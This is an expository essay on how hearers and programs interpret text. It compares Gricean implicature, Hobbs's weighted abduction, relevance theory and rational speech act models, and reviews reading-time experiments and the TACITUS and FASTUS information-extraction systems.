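When a reader asks why the writer mentioned Jack's rope, the thing to explain is no longer that Jack got a rope but that someone chose to say so. The philosopher Paul Grice built an account of conversation on questions of this kind. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines two people discussing a friend who has started work at a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on. The other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and "hasn't been to prison yet". (Hobbs retells the story with "hasn't embezzled any money yet".)

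Hardly any bank employee has been to prison, so the remark's truth needs no explanation, but it is odd that the speaker made it. Grice calls what a speaker suggests beyond what the words state an "implicature", and holds that hearers usually work it out by presuming that the speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs, says only what he believes and has evidence for, stays relevant and speaks clearly. The remark looks irrelevant unless the speaker thinks the friend might be dishonest, so the hearer concludes that the speaker does.

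Grice words this step as a deduction. The hearer can treat the irrelevance as merely apparent "if, and only if" the speaker thinks the friend is potentially dishonest. Like completion in the lawn example, "only if" makes the listed explanation the only one. But Grice has already mentioned another explanation, that the friend's colleagues are treacherous. The hearer is therefore choosing among explanations, so Hobbs seems right to call implicature a use of abduction, though Grice does not call it that.

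Another of Grice's examples shows how a hearer can rule out rival explanations. A teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and praises only his English and his attendance. The teacher can't be refusing to cooperate, because then he would not have written at all. He can't be ignorant either, since the student is his own. The remaining explanation is that he thinks the student is no good at philosophy and doesn't want to write it down. Someone helping to plan a trip who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" also gives less information than the hearer wants, but here ignorance is the natural explanation.

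Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, describes a related adjustment, which he calls accommodation. Someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" takes for granted that Fred has children. A hearer who didn't know this rarely objects, and starts to take it for granted too. That is why adding "and Fred has children" afterwards sounds odd, but saying it first does not. Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball, where the count stays at three balls even if the batter walks to first base as though it were four. His rule applies only if nobody objects, and only "within certain limits", which he doesn't specify.

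Weighted abduction assigns a cost to accommodation, such as $10 for assuming that an unfamiliar Boston office exists. Drawing on the philosopher Richmond Thomason, Hobbs suggests that hearers accommodate speakers through implicature. *Accommodation in a Language Game* (2015) also defends Thomason's broad use of "accommodation". Still, the two examples differ, because "All Fred's children are asleep" is acceptable only if Fred has children, whereas "he hasn't been to prison yet" is acceptable and true even if the friend is honest. Only the speaker's decision to say it suggests that the friend isn't.

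### The police and the demonstrators

A writer who puts two sentences side by side also gives the reader something to explain. One relation that can connect them, on Hobbs's account, is Explanation, in which the second situation could cause the first. (Lascarides and Asher inferred similar relations with default rules.) In "The police prohibited the women from demonstrating. They feared violence", the program has to find out whether the fear could have caused the prohibition. Let *x* stand for "they". With the rules about fear, violence and authority, the program can work backward from the prohibition:

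1. The police prohibited the demonstration because they are in authority and didn't want it.
2. They didn't want it because they didn't want violence, which demonstrations cause.
3. They didn't want violence because they feared it.
4. The text already mentions a fear of violence, which belongs to *x*. The program merges the two fears, and *x* becomes the police.

With the further rule that causality is transitive, it follows that the fear caused the prohibition. If *x* were the women, the same rules would imply that the women didn't want to demonstrate. The inference would stop there, because the women have no authority to prohibit anything and no axiom connects their reluctance with a police ban.

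The conclusion is defeasible. Hobbs imagines adding a third sentence, in which "they" were new to demonstrating and so didn't realise it could turn violent. The women are then the ones who feared violence, because the second sentence now contrasts with the third.

Winograd's original sentences state the causal link with the word "because", so the program must prove that link as part of the logical form instead of inferring it from the order of the sentences. For "because they advocated violence", Hobbs adds that people who demonstrate advocate something, and that advocating something tends to bring it about. The women are demonstrating, so they advocate something. Merging that with the advocacy in the text identifies "they" as the women, whose advocacy would tend to bring about violence.

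To get from there to the ban, the program also needs the premise that the police don't want violence. Hobbs doesn't list this premise, which the word "feared" supplied in the other version. It is easy to add, but someone has to notice that changing one verb made it necessary.

### Why say that boys will be boys?

These proofs give what Hobbs calls an informational account of a text, which explains the situation the text describes. An intentional account explains why the speaker chose to convey it. He relates the two in a formula, in which S is the speaker and H the hearer:

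intentional account = goal(S, cognize(H, informational account))

To "cognize" something is to believe it, consider it, or take any other mental attitude toward it. The hearer needs the informational account because the content of a remark is often the best evidence of the speaker's purpose, which is often just to convey that content. But the informational account can conflict with the account of the speaker's purpose.

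Norvig and Wilensky raised such a case against abductive interpretation. "Boys will be boys" is a tautology, so the minimal explanation of why it would be true is that it expresses a known truth. That explanation needs no assumptions, but a hearer who accepts it has missed the point. Grice had already discussed "War is war" and argued that the hearer must explain why the speaker chose this particular tautology.

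Hobbs replies with a playground scene. One parent tells another that her Johnny is certainly acting up today, and the second parent answers, "Boys will be boys." Hobbs simplifies this to "A boy is a boy" to avoid complications with plurals and tense. The sentence could mean that some particular boy is a boy, that being a boy implies being a boy, or that boys typically misbehave. The speaker intends the third reading, which is the worst of the three on the informational account alone.

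Only the last reading helps to explain why Johnny's mother spoke. On Hobbs's account, she wants the other parent to believe that she isn't responsible for the misbehaviour, and showing that it was unavoidable would help her do that. Johnny is unavoidably a boy, so she wants to convey that being a boy implies misbehaving. Saying "a boy is a boy" is one way to convey this.

Hobbs gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the reply works. Suppose that leaving a remark unexplained costs $20. The empty reading adds no cost for the content but leaves the remark unexplained, so its total is $20. The reading on which boys misbehave costs $8 for that assumption and $5 for assuming that the mother wants to avoid blame, so its total is only $13 and it is preferred. If an unexplained remark cost only $10, the empty reading would again have the lower total.

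The reply answers the objection in principle, since a program that must explain why the speaker spoke can no longer stop at an interpretation that needs no assumptions but gives the remark no point. It is less convincing as a method, because Hobbs himself supplies the mother's motive and the rule that "a boy is a boy" can mean that boys misbehave. A program would need some way to find these among the many reasons people have for speaking, and a penalty for failing to find any.

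### Lies, irony and puns

The same move lets a program consider that a speaker may be lying. When Mary says that she has killed herself, Norvig and Wilensky want a program to consider that she is lying, that the narrator is lying, or that she is speaking from the afterworld. The intentional account allows for either lie because "S wants H to believe *p*" can be true when *p* is false.

The hearer then has to weigh the reasons a speaker might have for saying something. Suppose 80% of a dealer's used cars have never crashed. He says "never crashed" about all of those, and also about half of the cars that have crashed. When he says it, the chance that it is true is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. The hearer needs an estimate of how often the dealer lies to calculate this, and Hobbs's formula doesn't provide one. Grice's presumption of cooperation doesn't help either, and Grice himself notes that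 a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead.

Irony is different because the speaker expects the hearer to notice the falsehood. In Grice's example, a man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend," to people who know what happened. He can't expect them to believe it, so they look for a related statement he could want to convey, and Grice takes the most obvious one to be the opposite. This explains why the hearers look for another meaning, but it does little to explain why a speaker would state the opposite of what he means. In *Notes on relevance theory*, Sperber (2019) reports that he and Deirdre Wilson came to reject both the idea that a breach of truthfulness triggers irony and the idea that simple opposition guides its interpretation.

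Puns cause a more technical problem. Norvig and Wilensky point out that the speaker of a pun wants the hearer to recover two interpretations, but these programs can recover only one. Grice's example is a British general who captured Sind and reported it in one Latin word, *peccavi*, meaning "I have sinned". Such a strange word makes sense only if he meant "I have Sind". Whether he was also confessing depends on whether he might think he had done wrong, perhaps by disobeying orders, and whether his readers would care. An intentional account can include both messages in the speaker's goal, but a search that returns only the best-scoring proof of the content will never find both.

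Hobbs works out only the tautology example. In the fuller theory that Norvig and Wilensky outline, the hearer must infer what the speaker said, what it represents and directly implies, and that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe it. The hearer then accepts whatever is compatible with existing beliefs, predicts what the speaker will say next, and acts. Norvig and Wilensky say that even this covers only successful, cooperative communication, and that a program should be able to skip most of these steps in ordinary cases.

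They also compare language with chess. A chess player wins by playing better than the opponent, but a hearer who finds a better interpretation than the one the speaker intended has misunderstood.

### Relevance theory

In relevance theory, the hearer works out what follows from a remark, whereas in Hobbs's account the hearer looks for what would explain it. Wilson and Sperber (1994), in *Outline of relevance theory*, hold that every utterance creates an expectation of relevance, and that the hearer prefers the interpretation that best satisfies it. An important way for a remark to be relevant is to have contextual implications. Wilson (2004), in *Relevance theory*, defines these as conclusions the hearer can deduce from the remark and the context together, but from neither alone.

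In an example from Grice, a driver standing beside a car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by says that there is a garage round the corner. If the context contains the statements that garages sell petrol and that this one is open, the driver can deduce that he can buy petrol round the corner. In Sperber and Wilson's theory, a deductive device in the hearer's mind makes this deduction. The device lacks rules such as the one that derives "P or Q" from P, because with them it could add pointless conclusions forever.

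The deduction is valid, but it doesn't determine which context the driver should use. If his context contained "garages employ mechanics" instead, the same device would derive that there is a mechanic round the corner, which would be the useful conclusion if his engine had failed. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, allow anything in the hearer's memory to serve as a premise. They therefore hold that the hearer can't deduce what the speaker meant, and that an interpretation can be confirmed but not proved. Their account resembles abduction, in which every step except the choice of H is deductive.

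The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could explain a process that draws on everything a person knows, and compared such processes with building scientific theories. Sperber and Wilson reply that a scientist can spend years considering remote evidence, while a hearer understands almost at once and uses only what comes to mind easily. Speakers also want to be understood and choose their words to help the hearer, while scientists get no such help from what they study.

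Sperber describes the resulting procedure as following the path of least effort and stopping when the interpretation is relevant enough. He now calls much of the book's chapter on inference "quite obsolete", because he and Wilson have changed their view of the mechanisms of inference. The stopping rule and the notion of contextual effects have lasted better than the original device.

Hobbs considers relevance theory and abduction "almost entirely compatible". In relevance theory, the hearer combines the content of a sentence with what they already know and tries to draw as many conclusions as possible, within limits. In abduction, the hearer replaces that content with a more specific proposition that implies it. The more specific proposition implies everything the original content does, and usually more, so explaining the sentence also gives the hearer more conclusions. For example, a mechanic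 who takes "fluid" to mean lube oil can draw all the conclusions that follow from its being a fluid, and others about lubrication.

The argument is valid for interpretations that make a sentence more specific, and Hobbs says that much of the work in relevance theory depends on these. But relevance theory also covers cases where the hearer loosens a word's meaning, such as metaphor, hyperbole and approximation. The intended meaning of "You are the cream in my coffee", another of Grice's examples, doesn't imply the literal one, so Hobbs's argument doesn't apply. His method does let a word stand for something related to it, but that is an addition to the argument from P and Q.

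The theories also limit the search differently. Both need a limit because a more specific P nearly always yields more conclusions. Relevance theory limits the search by mental effort, while weighted abduction limits it by the cost of assumptions, which is supposed to reflect how risky they are. But an improbable assumption can take very little effort. In the story of happy John and the winning lottery number, the thought that he won is very improbable, yet it comes to mind easily and has many consequences. Relevance theory, unlike costs based on frequency, correctly predicts that people will choose this reading. It would therefore be fairer to call the theories "largely compatible" than "almost entirely" so.

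### Putting probabilities on what the speaker would have said

Hobbs left one common kind of implicature for later research. "John has three children" is true even if John has five, but hearers take it to mean exactly three. Hobbs sketches their reasoning as follows. The speaker probably means exactly three, because if she had meant at least three, she would have said something else. Sperber thinks Bayesian methods might be useful for modelling comprehension, but finds that researchers have mostly used them to formalise "quite shallow pragmatic hypotheses".

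The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned reasoning like this into a calculation in 2012, and it became the basis of rational speech act models. The models have three parts, in which *m* is a meaning and *u* an utterance:

- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if *u* is true of *m*, and 0 if it is false.
- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ [L₀(m | u) × e<sup>−cost(u)</sup>]<sup>α</sup>
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S₁(u | m)

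The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each set of results has to be scaled to add up to 1. The cost of an utterance might be its length. The number α, called rationality, measures how strongly the speaker favours informative utterances. The last line is Bayes' rule, with the speaker's choice of words as the observation.

Suppose a teacher says, "Some of the students passed." The possible meanings are "some but not all" and "all", with equal priors, and the teacher could have said either "some" or "all". Neither word has a cost, and α is 1.

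1. "Some" is true in both cases, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only if everyone passed, so it gets the listener to that meaning with probability 1.
2. If only some passed, the speaker has to say "some". If all passed, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" one time in three.
3. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener compares 0.5 × 1 with 0.5 × ⅓. The probability of "some but not all" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167), or 0.75.

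With α at 4, the probability rises to 0.94. It never reaches 1 for any finite α, which suits an inference that the speaker can cancel by adding "in fact, all of them did".

The result also depends on which utterances the speaker could have used. Suppose the teacher could also say "some but not all", with no penalty for the longer phrase. A speaker who means that will now say just "some" one time in three, as often as a speaker who means "all", so the probability falls back to 0.5 and the implicature disappears. Giving the longer phrase a penalty of 1 raises the probability to about 0.63. The modeller's list of alternatives therefore influences the result much as the list of abducible statements does in a logic program.

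The model can also give too much weight to priors. Marbles dropped into water will almost certainly all sink. With a prior of 0.9 for "all", the model still assigns an 81% probability to all of them having sunk after the listener hears "Some of the marbles sank". Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Goodman tested sentences like this in *Wonky Worlds* (2015) and found that the model greatly overestimated the effect of world knowledge on people's interpretations. Its predictions improved when the listener in the model could suspect that the speaker was relying on different background knowledge, for instance that these marbles were unusual. The listener then uses the odd remark to revise assumptions about what is normal, much as Grice's hearer revises his opinion of the friend at the bank after an odd remark.

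Frank and Goodman had tested their original model with a simpler task. People saw three objects and bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word, such as "blue". The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average bets. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, ran three further experiments and compared the model with a literal listener model, which used only word meanings and the prior probability of each object. The full model again fitted the answers well, but no better than the literal listener model. People playing the speaker chose informative words, but people playing the listener rarely took this into account. In most conditions where such reasoning could have mattered, the full model predicted that listeners would behave as if they weren't reasoning about the speaker's choice, so its close fit is weak evidence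 that they were.

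## What people infer when they read

People often reason less about the speaker when they listen than rational speech act models predict, and they may also explain less when they read than an abductive program does. If understanding a text means explaining it, readers should work out causes as they read, not only when asked afterwards why something happened. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by timing how long people spend on a sentence or word.

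*Text and picture integration during bridging information processing* recounts one of the earliest tests, which Haviland and Clark ran in 1974. People read that Eugene "went to a lot of parties" last Christmas, and then that this Christmas "he got very drunk again". The word "again" makes sense only if Eugene had been drunk before, so the reader has to assume that he got drunk at the parties. Psychologists call this assumption a bridging inference, because it connects a sentence to what came before. People spent significantly longer on the second sentence than they did when the first had said outright that Eugene got drunk. In Lewis's terms, they took longer because they had to accommodate what "again" presupposes.

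### Search for reasons, or do the minimum

In *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) argue that readers do much more than fill such gaps. On their "constructionist" theory, readers search for meaning as they build a mental model of the situation. They try to connect each sentence with its neighbours and with the text as a whole, and to explain why the text mentions particular actions and events. The theory therefore predicts that readers routinely infer what caused an event and what larger goal a character has in doing something. For example, someone who reads that a woman is packing a suitcase should infer that she is going on a trip.

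McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) proposed a "minimalist" alternative, in which readers automatically make an inference only if it rests on easily available information, from the text or from general knowledge, or if the text would not be locally coherent without it. Local coherence means that a sentence makes sense together with the one or two before it. McKoon and Ratcliff accept that people can also work out why a character acts, but think they do so deliberately, starting from the sparser representation they form automatically as they read.

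Both theories predict the inference about Eugene, since "again" requires it. The inference from the suitcase to a trip is harder to classify. The sentence makes sense without the trip, but a minimalist could say that suitcases bring trips to mind so easily that readers make the inference automatically. *Minimalism versus constructionism* criticizes minimalism on similar grounds, calling it a hedged and less testable version of an older theory. It also argues that local coherence itself often depends on the processes that constructionists describe. The criticism about testability is fair unless experimenters can measure what is "easily available" separately from the inferences they want to predict.

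There is decent evidence that readers infer goals. In *Inferred goals in narratives* (2003), the experimenters had people read paragraphs that either stated a character's goal or only implied it, and that later described an event consistent or inconsistent with the goal. They measured reading times, eye movements and later recall, and concluded that readers infer the goal as they read. *Superordinate Goal Inferences* tested whether this also happens when text is presented rapidly. Good comprehenders responded faster to words related to the larger goal within 250 milliseconds, but poor comprehenders did not, so what people infer may differ from reader to reader.

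### Who dropped the knife?

The best-documented experiments on the minimalist side concern a simpler inference, working out who a pronoun refers to. McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, describes experiments in which people read three-sentence texts one word at a time, at 250 milliseconds per word. In one text, Mary and John are doing the dishes. Mary accidentally scratches John with a knife, "and then she dropped it on the counter". At some point a test word appeared, and the reader had to decide as quickly as possible whether it had occurred in the text.

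The reasoning behind the test is that understanding "she" as Mary should bring Mary to mind, so that readers recognise her name faster than John's. In one of the experiments, the average response times in milliseconds were these:

| Test word | Just before "she" | After the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 675 | 697 |
| John | 654 | 695 |
| dishes | 705 | 784 |

After the sentence, response times to the two names differed by 2 milliseconds. Readers also made more errors on Mary's name than on John's, 7% against 2%. McKoon concludes that readers had not identified the pronoun with Mary, although she is the only woman of the two characters. Slowing the text to more than 450 milliseconds per word made no difference, even when questions about who had done what followed. The correct name had an advantage only when the texts were also shortened to a single sentence, which let readers anticipate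 both the pronoun and the question.

A null result like this could mean the test is too weak to detect anything. To check, McKoon mixed in texts that begin with a burglar looking at a garage and end with "the criminal" slipping away from a streetlamp. At the same reading speed, readers recognised "burglar" faster after these texts than after versions in which a cat slipped away instead. They also recognised "garage" faster, and the similarity in meaning between "criminal" and "burglar" can't explain that. The method can therefore detect that a reader has worked out who a phrase refers to.

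This fits poorly with interpretation as abduction. When Schüller's program is given that Mary lost her father and that "she" is depressed, it merges Mary with "she" because merging lowers the cost. McKoon's readers could have made an equally easy merger but apparently didn't. They seem to have inferred even a little less than the minimalist hypothesis predicts, since knowing who dropped the knife looks like part of local coherence. McKoon suggests that readers attach the new information to whatever is currently in focus, which here is both characters.

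She also warns against taking the result as typical, because writers mostly use a pronoun when only one candidate is in focus. In another of her texts, Sam has taken up deer hunting and thinks that "they are really exciting to track". Readers recognised "deer" faster after this sentence (948 milliseconds) than after a final sentence without the pronoun (1,070 milliseconds), so they do seem to have understood that "they" meant deer.

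### The missing premise about spray cans

Readers in experiments on causes may not know the causal rule, a problem that experiments on pronouns mostly avoid. In *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, Noordman, Vonk and colleagues review a long series of their own studies on this. One text about spray cans included the claim that chlorine compounds work well as propellants because they react with hardly anything else. The word "because" marks the second half as an explanation of the first, but the explanation also requires the premise that a propellant must not react with the product in the can.

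Half the time, an earlier sentence stated this premise. Leaving it out did not reliably slow readers at the "because" sentence, though it should have if they normally work the premise out for themselves. When they judged the premise true or false after reading, they took about 300 milliseconds longer if the text had not stated it, which suggests they worked it out only then.

In a follow-up, the text stated the opposite, that propellants *must* combine with the product. Of the people asked to check the texts for possible improvements, 76% missed the contradiction. Of those told there might be an inconsistency, 45% still missed it.

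Noordman and colleagues describe the missing premise as the major premise of a syllogism, which makes the reader's task look like deduction. But the spray can argument isn't strictly valid even with the premise added. "Good propellants don't react with the product" does not imply that whatever doesn't react is a good propellant, and inferring that it does is affirming the consequent. Even if the argument were valid, the reader's task would be abduction. The text already gives the conclusion and a reason for it, and the reader has to find the rule that would make the reason explain the conclusion, so the hypothesis is a general rule instead of a particular fact.

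With the weights that Hobbs and colleagues used, weighted abduction penalizes an unexplained relation more heavily than any other assumption, yet these readers hardly slowed down when they left one unexplained.

Other readers did draw the inference when they had a reason to. They had to answer a question such as "How do spray cans work?" or check each sentence for inconsistency with what came before. The table gives reading times for the causal sentence or, in the last two rows, for its "because" clause.

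| Readers and task | Premise stated (ms) | Premise left out (ms) | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 3,807 | 3,921 | No |
| Question about the causal relation | 4,700 | 5,411 | Yes |
| Question about another part of the text | 4,243 | 4,014 | No |
| Checking for inconsistencies | 5,478 | 6,093 | Yes |
| Experts reading about economics | 3,027 | 3,449 | Yes |
| Non-experts reading about economics | 3,734 | 3,845 | No |

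The economics experiment is the strongest of these, because Noordman and colleagues first measured what people knew. They questioned advanced doctoral students in economics and others in fields such as psychology and linguistics, and picked 30 sets of concepts that both groups knew equally well. The economists rated their familiarity with the *relations* between these concepts at 6.22 on a seven-point scale, and the others at 3.91. Experts and non-experts then read texts of about nine sentences built on these relations. One text said that American exports had fallen because rising inflation was weakening the country's competitive position. The unstated premise was that a weaker competitive position reduces exports.

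Leaving the premise out slowed the experts' reading by 422 milliseconds and the non-experts' by 111, which was not a reliable difference. That the experts supplied the missing premise themselves is a better explanation than the repetition of words such as "exports", because the premise repeated those words for the non-experts too.

The experiment fits both the constructionist and minimalist accounts, which is partly why the dispute has softened. Constructionists can point out that the experts were looking for reasons, while minimalists can point out that the reasons were easily available to them. Noordman and colleagues now favour a "memory-based" view, in which the type of inference matters less than whether the text, the reader's goals and the reader's knowledge together bring the needed information to mind.

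Readers may need a prompt to infer even familiar causes. The same group tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "Mr. Smith was delayed because there was a large traffic jam", with or without "because". Readers spent 512 milliseconds on the final words with "because" and 448 without it. In a second experiment, people who had read the version with "because" were quicker to confirm that traffic jams cause delay (2,317 milliseconds against 2,406), as one would expect if they had already drawn the inference. This suggests that the longer reading time wasn't just a sign that "because" makes a sentence harder.

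A 2023 review of research on language and causation, *Causal inference*, reports that connectives such as "because" usually make the text after them *faster* to read. Both findings can be true if the connective helps people read most of a clause faster and then makes them pause at the end to check the link. Hobbs's program tries to relate every pair of adjacent sentences, with or without a connective. Ordinary readers of these texts apparently didn't, although the economists made their inferences even without "because".

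### Backward to causes, forward to consequences

All the causal inferences so far run backward, from an event to what would explain it. Readers could also infer forward, by predicting what will happen next. Such a prediction has the form of a deduction, though usually from a rule with exceptions. If readers are mainly trying to explain what they read, they should draw backward inferences readily and make predictions only when something in the text calls for them.

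Researchers usually test whether a reader has predicted an event by showing a word and timing how quickly the reader says it aloud. *Attentional Competition and Semantic Integration in Low- and High-Span Readers* gives the example of a reader who has inferred that a vase broke and so says "broke" sooner. McDaniel, Schmalhofer and Keefe (2001), in *What is minimal about predictive inferences?*, report that this advantage typically appears if the word comes straight after the sentence that makes the event predictable, but disappears if another sentence comes in between. They conclude that readers draw even highly predictable inferences only minimally.

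Competition between possible outcomes may also interfere with prediction. *Making and revising predictive inferences during Chinese narrative text reading* reports that when a text leaves more than one outcome open, some experiments find no prediction, while others find that readers make one and remember it. Readers don't have to choose an outcome, since the next sentence will often reveal what happened.

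This fits the idea that readers explain more than they predict, but backward inferences fade too. When Noordman and colleagues asked experts to verify the unstated premise immediately after the economics sentence, they took 350 milliseconds longer than if the text had stated it. When asked at the end of the text, they took almost 1,300 milliseconds longer. The experts had evidently drawn the inference and then partly forgotten it. So fading shows that people remember what they read better than what they inferred, but not that predictions are a weaker kind of inference.

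### Brain responses to sunburn

Brain recordings give finer timing. The N400 is a negative voltage that appears roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context badly. *The Processing of Causal and Hierarchical Relations in Semantic Memory* describes an earlier experiment in which people read that Jill had sunburn. The N400 was smallest when the preceding text gave a direct cause, larger when the cause was indirect, and largest when there was no clear cause, as when Jill tanned well and had put on sunscreen. The experimenters kept the strength of association between the words constant, so the result can't be due to a word like "sunscreen" merely bringing "sunburn" to mind.

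Readers therefore register whether an event has a cause within about half a second of reading about it, but the N400 doesn't show how. Someone who reads that Jill forgot her sunscreen might predict a sunburn, or might look back for a cause only after reading about the sunburn. Either would make the word "sunburn" easier to fit in.

A more recent study, *Neural correlates in the time course of inferences* (Urrutia, Pino and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. Urrutia and colleagues recorded brain responses from 63 Chilean students with reading difficulties and analysed the data from 58. The students read two-sentence stories. In one, a student opens a book to prepare for an exam and feels three hours later that he knows the material. They then saw a string of letters such as "study" and decided whether it was a real word. Words that ended sentences in familiar stories produced larger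 negative responses than those in less familiar ones, although familiarity might be expected to make reading easier. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the students' trouble with recognising words, but no skilled readers did the same task, so it is hard to know whether the trouble is specific to these students. The effects they report at the final letter string were for invented words, so they are not direct evidence that the stories had brought "study" to mind.

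### Recall without a proof

The economics results are what an abductive program would produce if the non-experts' background theory lacked the rule about exports. But Noordman and colleagues explain them without assuming that readers construct a proof. On the memory-based view, each incoming word activates items in memory in proportion to how well they match it, a process researchers call resonance. If "exports" and "competitive position" activate a stored link between them, the reader adds that link to the representation of the text. The reader doesn't have to add up the costs of rival explanations or check that the result is consistent, and the many readers who missed the contradiction about propellants evidently didn't check.

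Reading times can't easily separate the two accounts, because both predict that readers will draw an inference only when the relevant knowledge is available. A better test would give readers two equally familiar causes, only one of which also explained something else in the text. If readers preferred the cause that explained more, this would suggest that they compare whole explanations, as weighted abduction does when it merges assumptions. However, resonance might produce the same preference if two cues activated the same memory.

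Simulations of human readers have not settled the matter either. Noordman and colleagues point out that several early models contained little beyond the knowledge needed for one particular text, so the modeller had done most of the inferring. Hobbs's program has the same problem because its axioms are convenient ones. Noordman and colleagues think computational models have yet to explain how people find the one relevant fact among everything they know.

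A program doesn't have to read as people do, either. A person can leave "she" unresolved with little harm, because they can go back if it turns out to matter who dropped the knife. A program that reads reports about broken compressors is used for a different purpose, and its users are unlikely to want it to miss a contradiction just because three in four people would.

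## Logic-based programs tested on real texts

A program that looks for contradictions and compares rival explanations does more work than most human readers seem to, which takes time. The time needed depends partly on whether the task is abduction or deduction, because abduction is harder to compute.

### How hard the search can get

In propositional logic, the simplest kind, each statement is either true or false. To decide whether T entails Q, a program must check that no assignment of true and false makes all of T true and Q false. With 30 statements there are about a billion assignments. A single counterexample shows that Q does not follow, and anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly. Problems whose "no" answers are easy to confirm in this way form the class coNP. Entailment is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. No known method solves every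 entailment problem in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Abduction adds a second search to this one. With 20 abducible statements there are about a million candidates for H, and each needs its own entailment and consistency checks. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even if a program could answer every entailment question instantly, searching through the candidates would still be as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer is easy to confirm.

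Simpler rules make both deduction and abduction easier. A Horn rule, such as "if it rained, the lawn is wet", has at most one conclusion, so it can't conclude "A or B". With propositional Horn rules, a program can decide entailment in time proportional to the length of the theory, and deciding whether an explanation exists is NP-complete. If the theory also contains nothing that could produce a contradiction, the program can check whether an explanation exists by assuming every abducible statement at once and seeing whether the observation follows. Finding the explanation whose assumptions have the lowest total weight is still hard.

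Tom Bylander and colleagues (1991) looked for the source of the difficulty. They defined abduction as finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data, and showed that this is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. A problem can be hard because some hypotheses exclude one another, as the two meanings of "duck" do, or because some cancel the effects of others, as sunscreen cancels the effect of the sun. Requiring the most plausible combination can also make a problem hard by itself. They found a restricted class of problems that a program can solve quickly, but texts often fall outside it. Finding an explanation that is merely good enough is also NP-hard, on any reasonable definition of "good enough". Limiting how causes and effects connect can help.

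All of these results concern the worst case, so they don't show how hard it is to reason with the theories needed for ordinary sentences. That may be easier, since a sentence contains few observations and the useful chains of rules may be short. Only tests on texts can settle this question and show whether the best-scoring explanation is the right one.

### TACITUS reads the news

Hobbs writes in *TACITUS* that SRI's program of the same name processed reports on naval equipment failures, naval operations and terrorism. The terrorism reports were the most informative test. In May 1991, fifteen groups took part in MUC-3, an evaluation in which programs read 100 new articles, each about a page long, on terrorism in Latin America. For each incident, a program had to fill in a form with the date, place, perpetrators, victims and damage.

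Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, in *Robust Processing of Real-World Natural-Language Texts*, show how much knowledge a short report can require. A cargo train in Peru "was derailed before dawn today after hitting a dynamite charge". To classify this as a bombing, the program needs to know that:

- dynamite is a substance, and a compound noun can name an object by what it is made of;
- things made of dynamite are bombs, and hitting a bomb makes it explode;
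- explosions cause damage, and derailing is a kind of damage;
- planting a bomb is a terrorist act.

If one of these rules is missing, the program can still assume what it can't prove. Without the rule that hitting a bomb makes it explode, the program could still work out that the charge was a bomb. But it might have trouble with the next sentence, which reports that an inspector died in "the explosion".

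The evaluators measured recall, the share of the right answers that a program found, and precision, the share of its answers that were right. TACITUS had a recall of 25% and a precision of 48%. For incidents that it correctly identified, its recall was 44% and its precision was 65%. Its overall precision was the highest of the fifteen entries, and its overall recall was somewhere in the middle.

The same program had a recall of 37% on the 100 articles that SRI had used to develop it, compared with 25% on new articles. The difference is a rough measure of how closely the developers had fitted the program to the first set. In *SRI International's TACITUS System*, Hobbs says that only about 20 core axioms carried over from naval operations to terrorism, and he expects little more to carry over to another subject. He also warns against giving the scores too much weight, because mishandling one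 semicolon could lower recall by four percentage points.

Hobbs and colleagues traced every missing or wrong entry for the first 20 test articles to its cause. Of the 269 mistakes, 124 came from interpretation rather than earlier stages such as parsing.

| Cause | Mistakes | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing simple axiom | 49 | The program didn't know that "bishop" is a profession |
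| Search ran out of time | 28 | The program had to use a partial interpretation |
| Wrong merging | 25 | The program took two similar things to be one |
| Missing complex axiom or theory | 14 | No rule linked events reported as simultaneous by cause |
| Axiom too broad | 8 | "Damage to the economy" counted as terrorism |

Missing axioms account for 63 of the 124 mistakes. The 28 time-outs (23%) are failures of search. The 25 wrong mergers are harder to classify. Hobbs and colleagues blame the knowledge base for not ruling them out, but the method made the program treat similar things as identical unless something prevented it. A more cautious method would have needed less knowledge to avoid the same mistakes.

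Adding axioms can also cause time-outs, much as the rule about places slowed the program in the Catalonia example. The program then misses an interpretation that its own knowledge entails. TACITUS therefore started by assuming the whole sentence without proof and then looked for better explanations one at a time, so that it could stop at any point and still have an interpretation. This nearly eliminated complete failures from lack of computing resources and roughly halved the errors from that cause.

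### Eleven minutes instead of 36 hours

TACITUS took 36 hours to process 100 articles. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues call this embarrassing in *SRI International*, which describes FASTUS, the program that replaced TACITUS. FASTUS processed 100 articles in 11 minutes. *SRI International FASTUS System MUC-4 Test Results and Analysis*, by Appelt, Bear and colleagues, describes the change as a significant departure from SRI's earlier designs.

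FASTUS used pattern matching instead of abduction. It searched for 253 trigger words, grouped the words around them into short phrases, and compared the phrases with 95 patterns, such as "killing of" followed by a victim. A University of Massachusetts program had done well at MUC-3 with similarly simple methods. In the 1992 evaluation, FASTUS had a recall of 44% and a precision of 55%. Its recall was much higher than that of TACITUS, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the articles were different.

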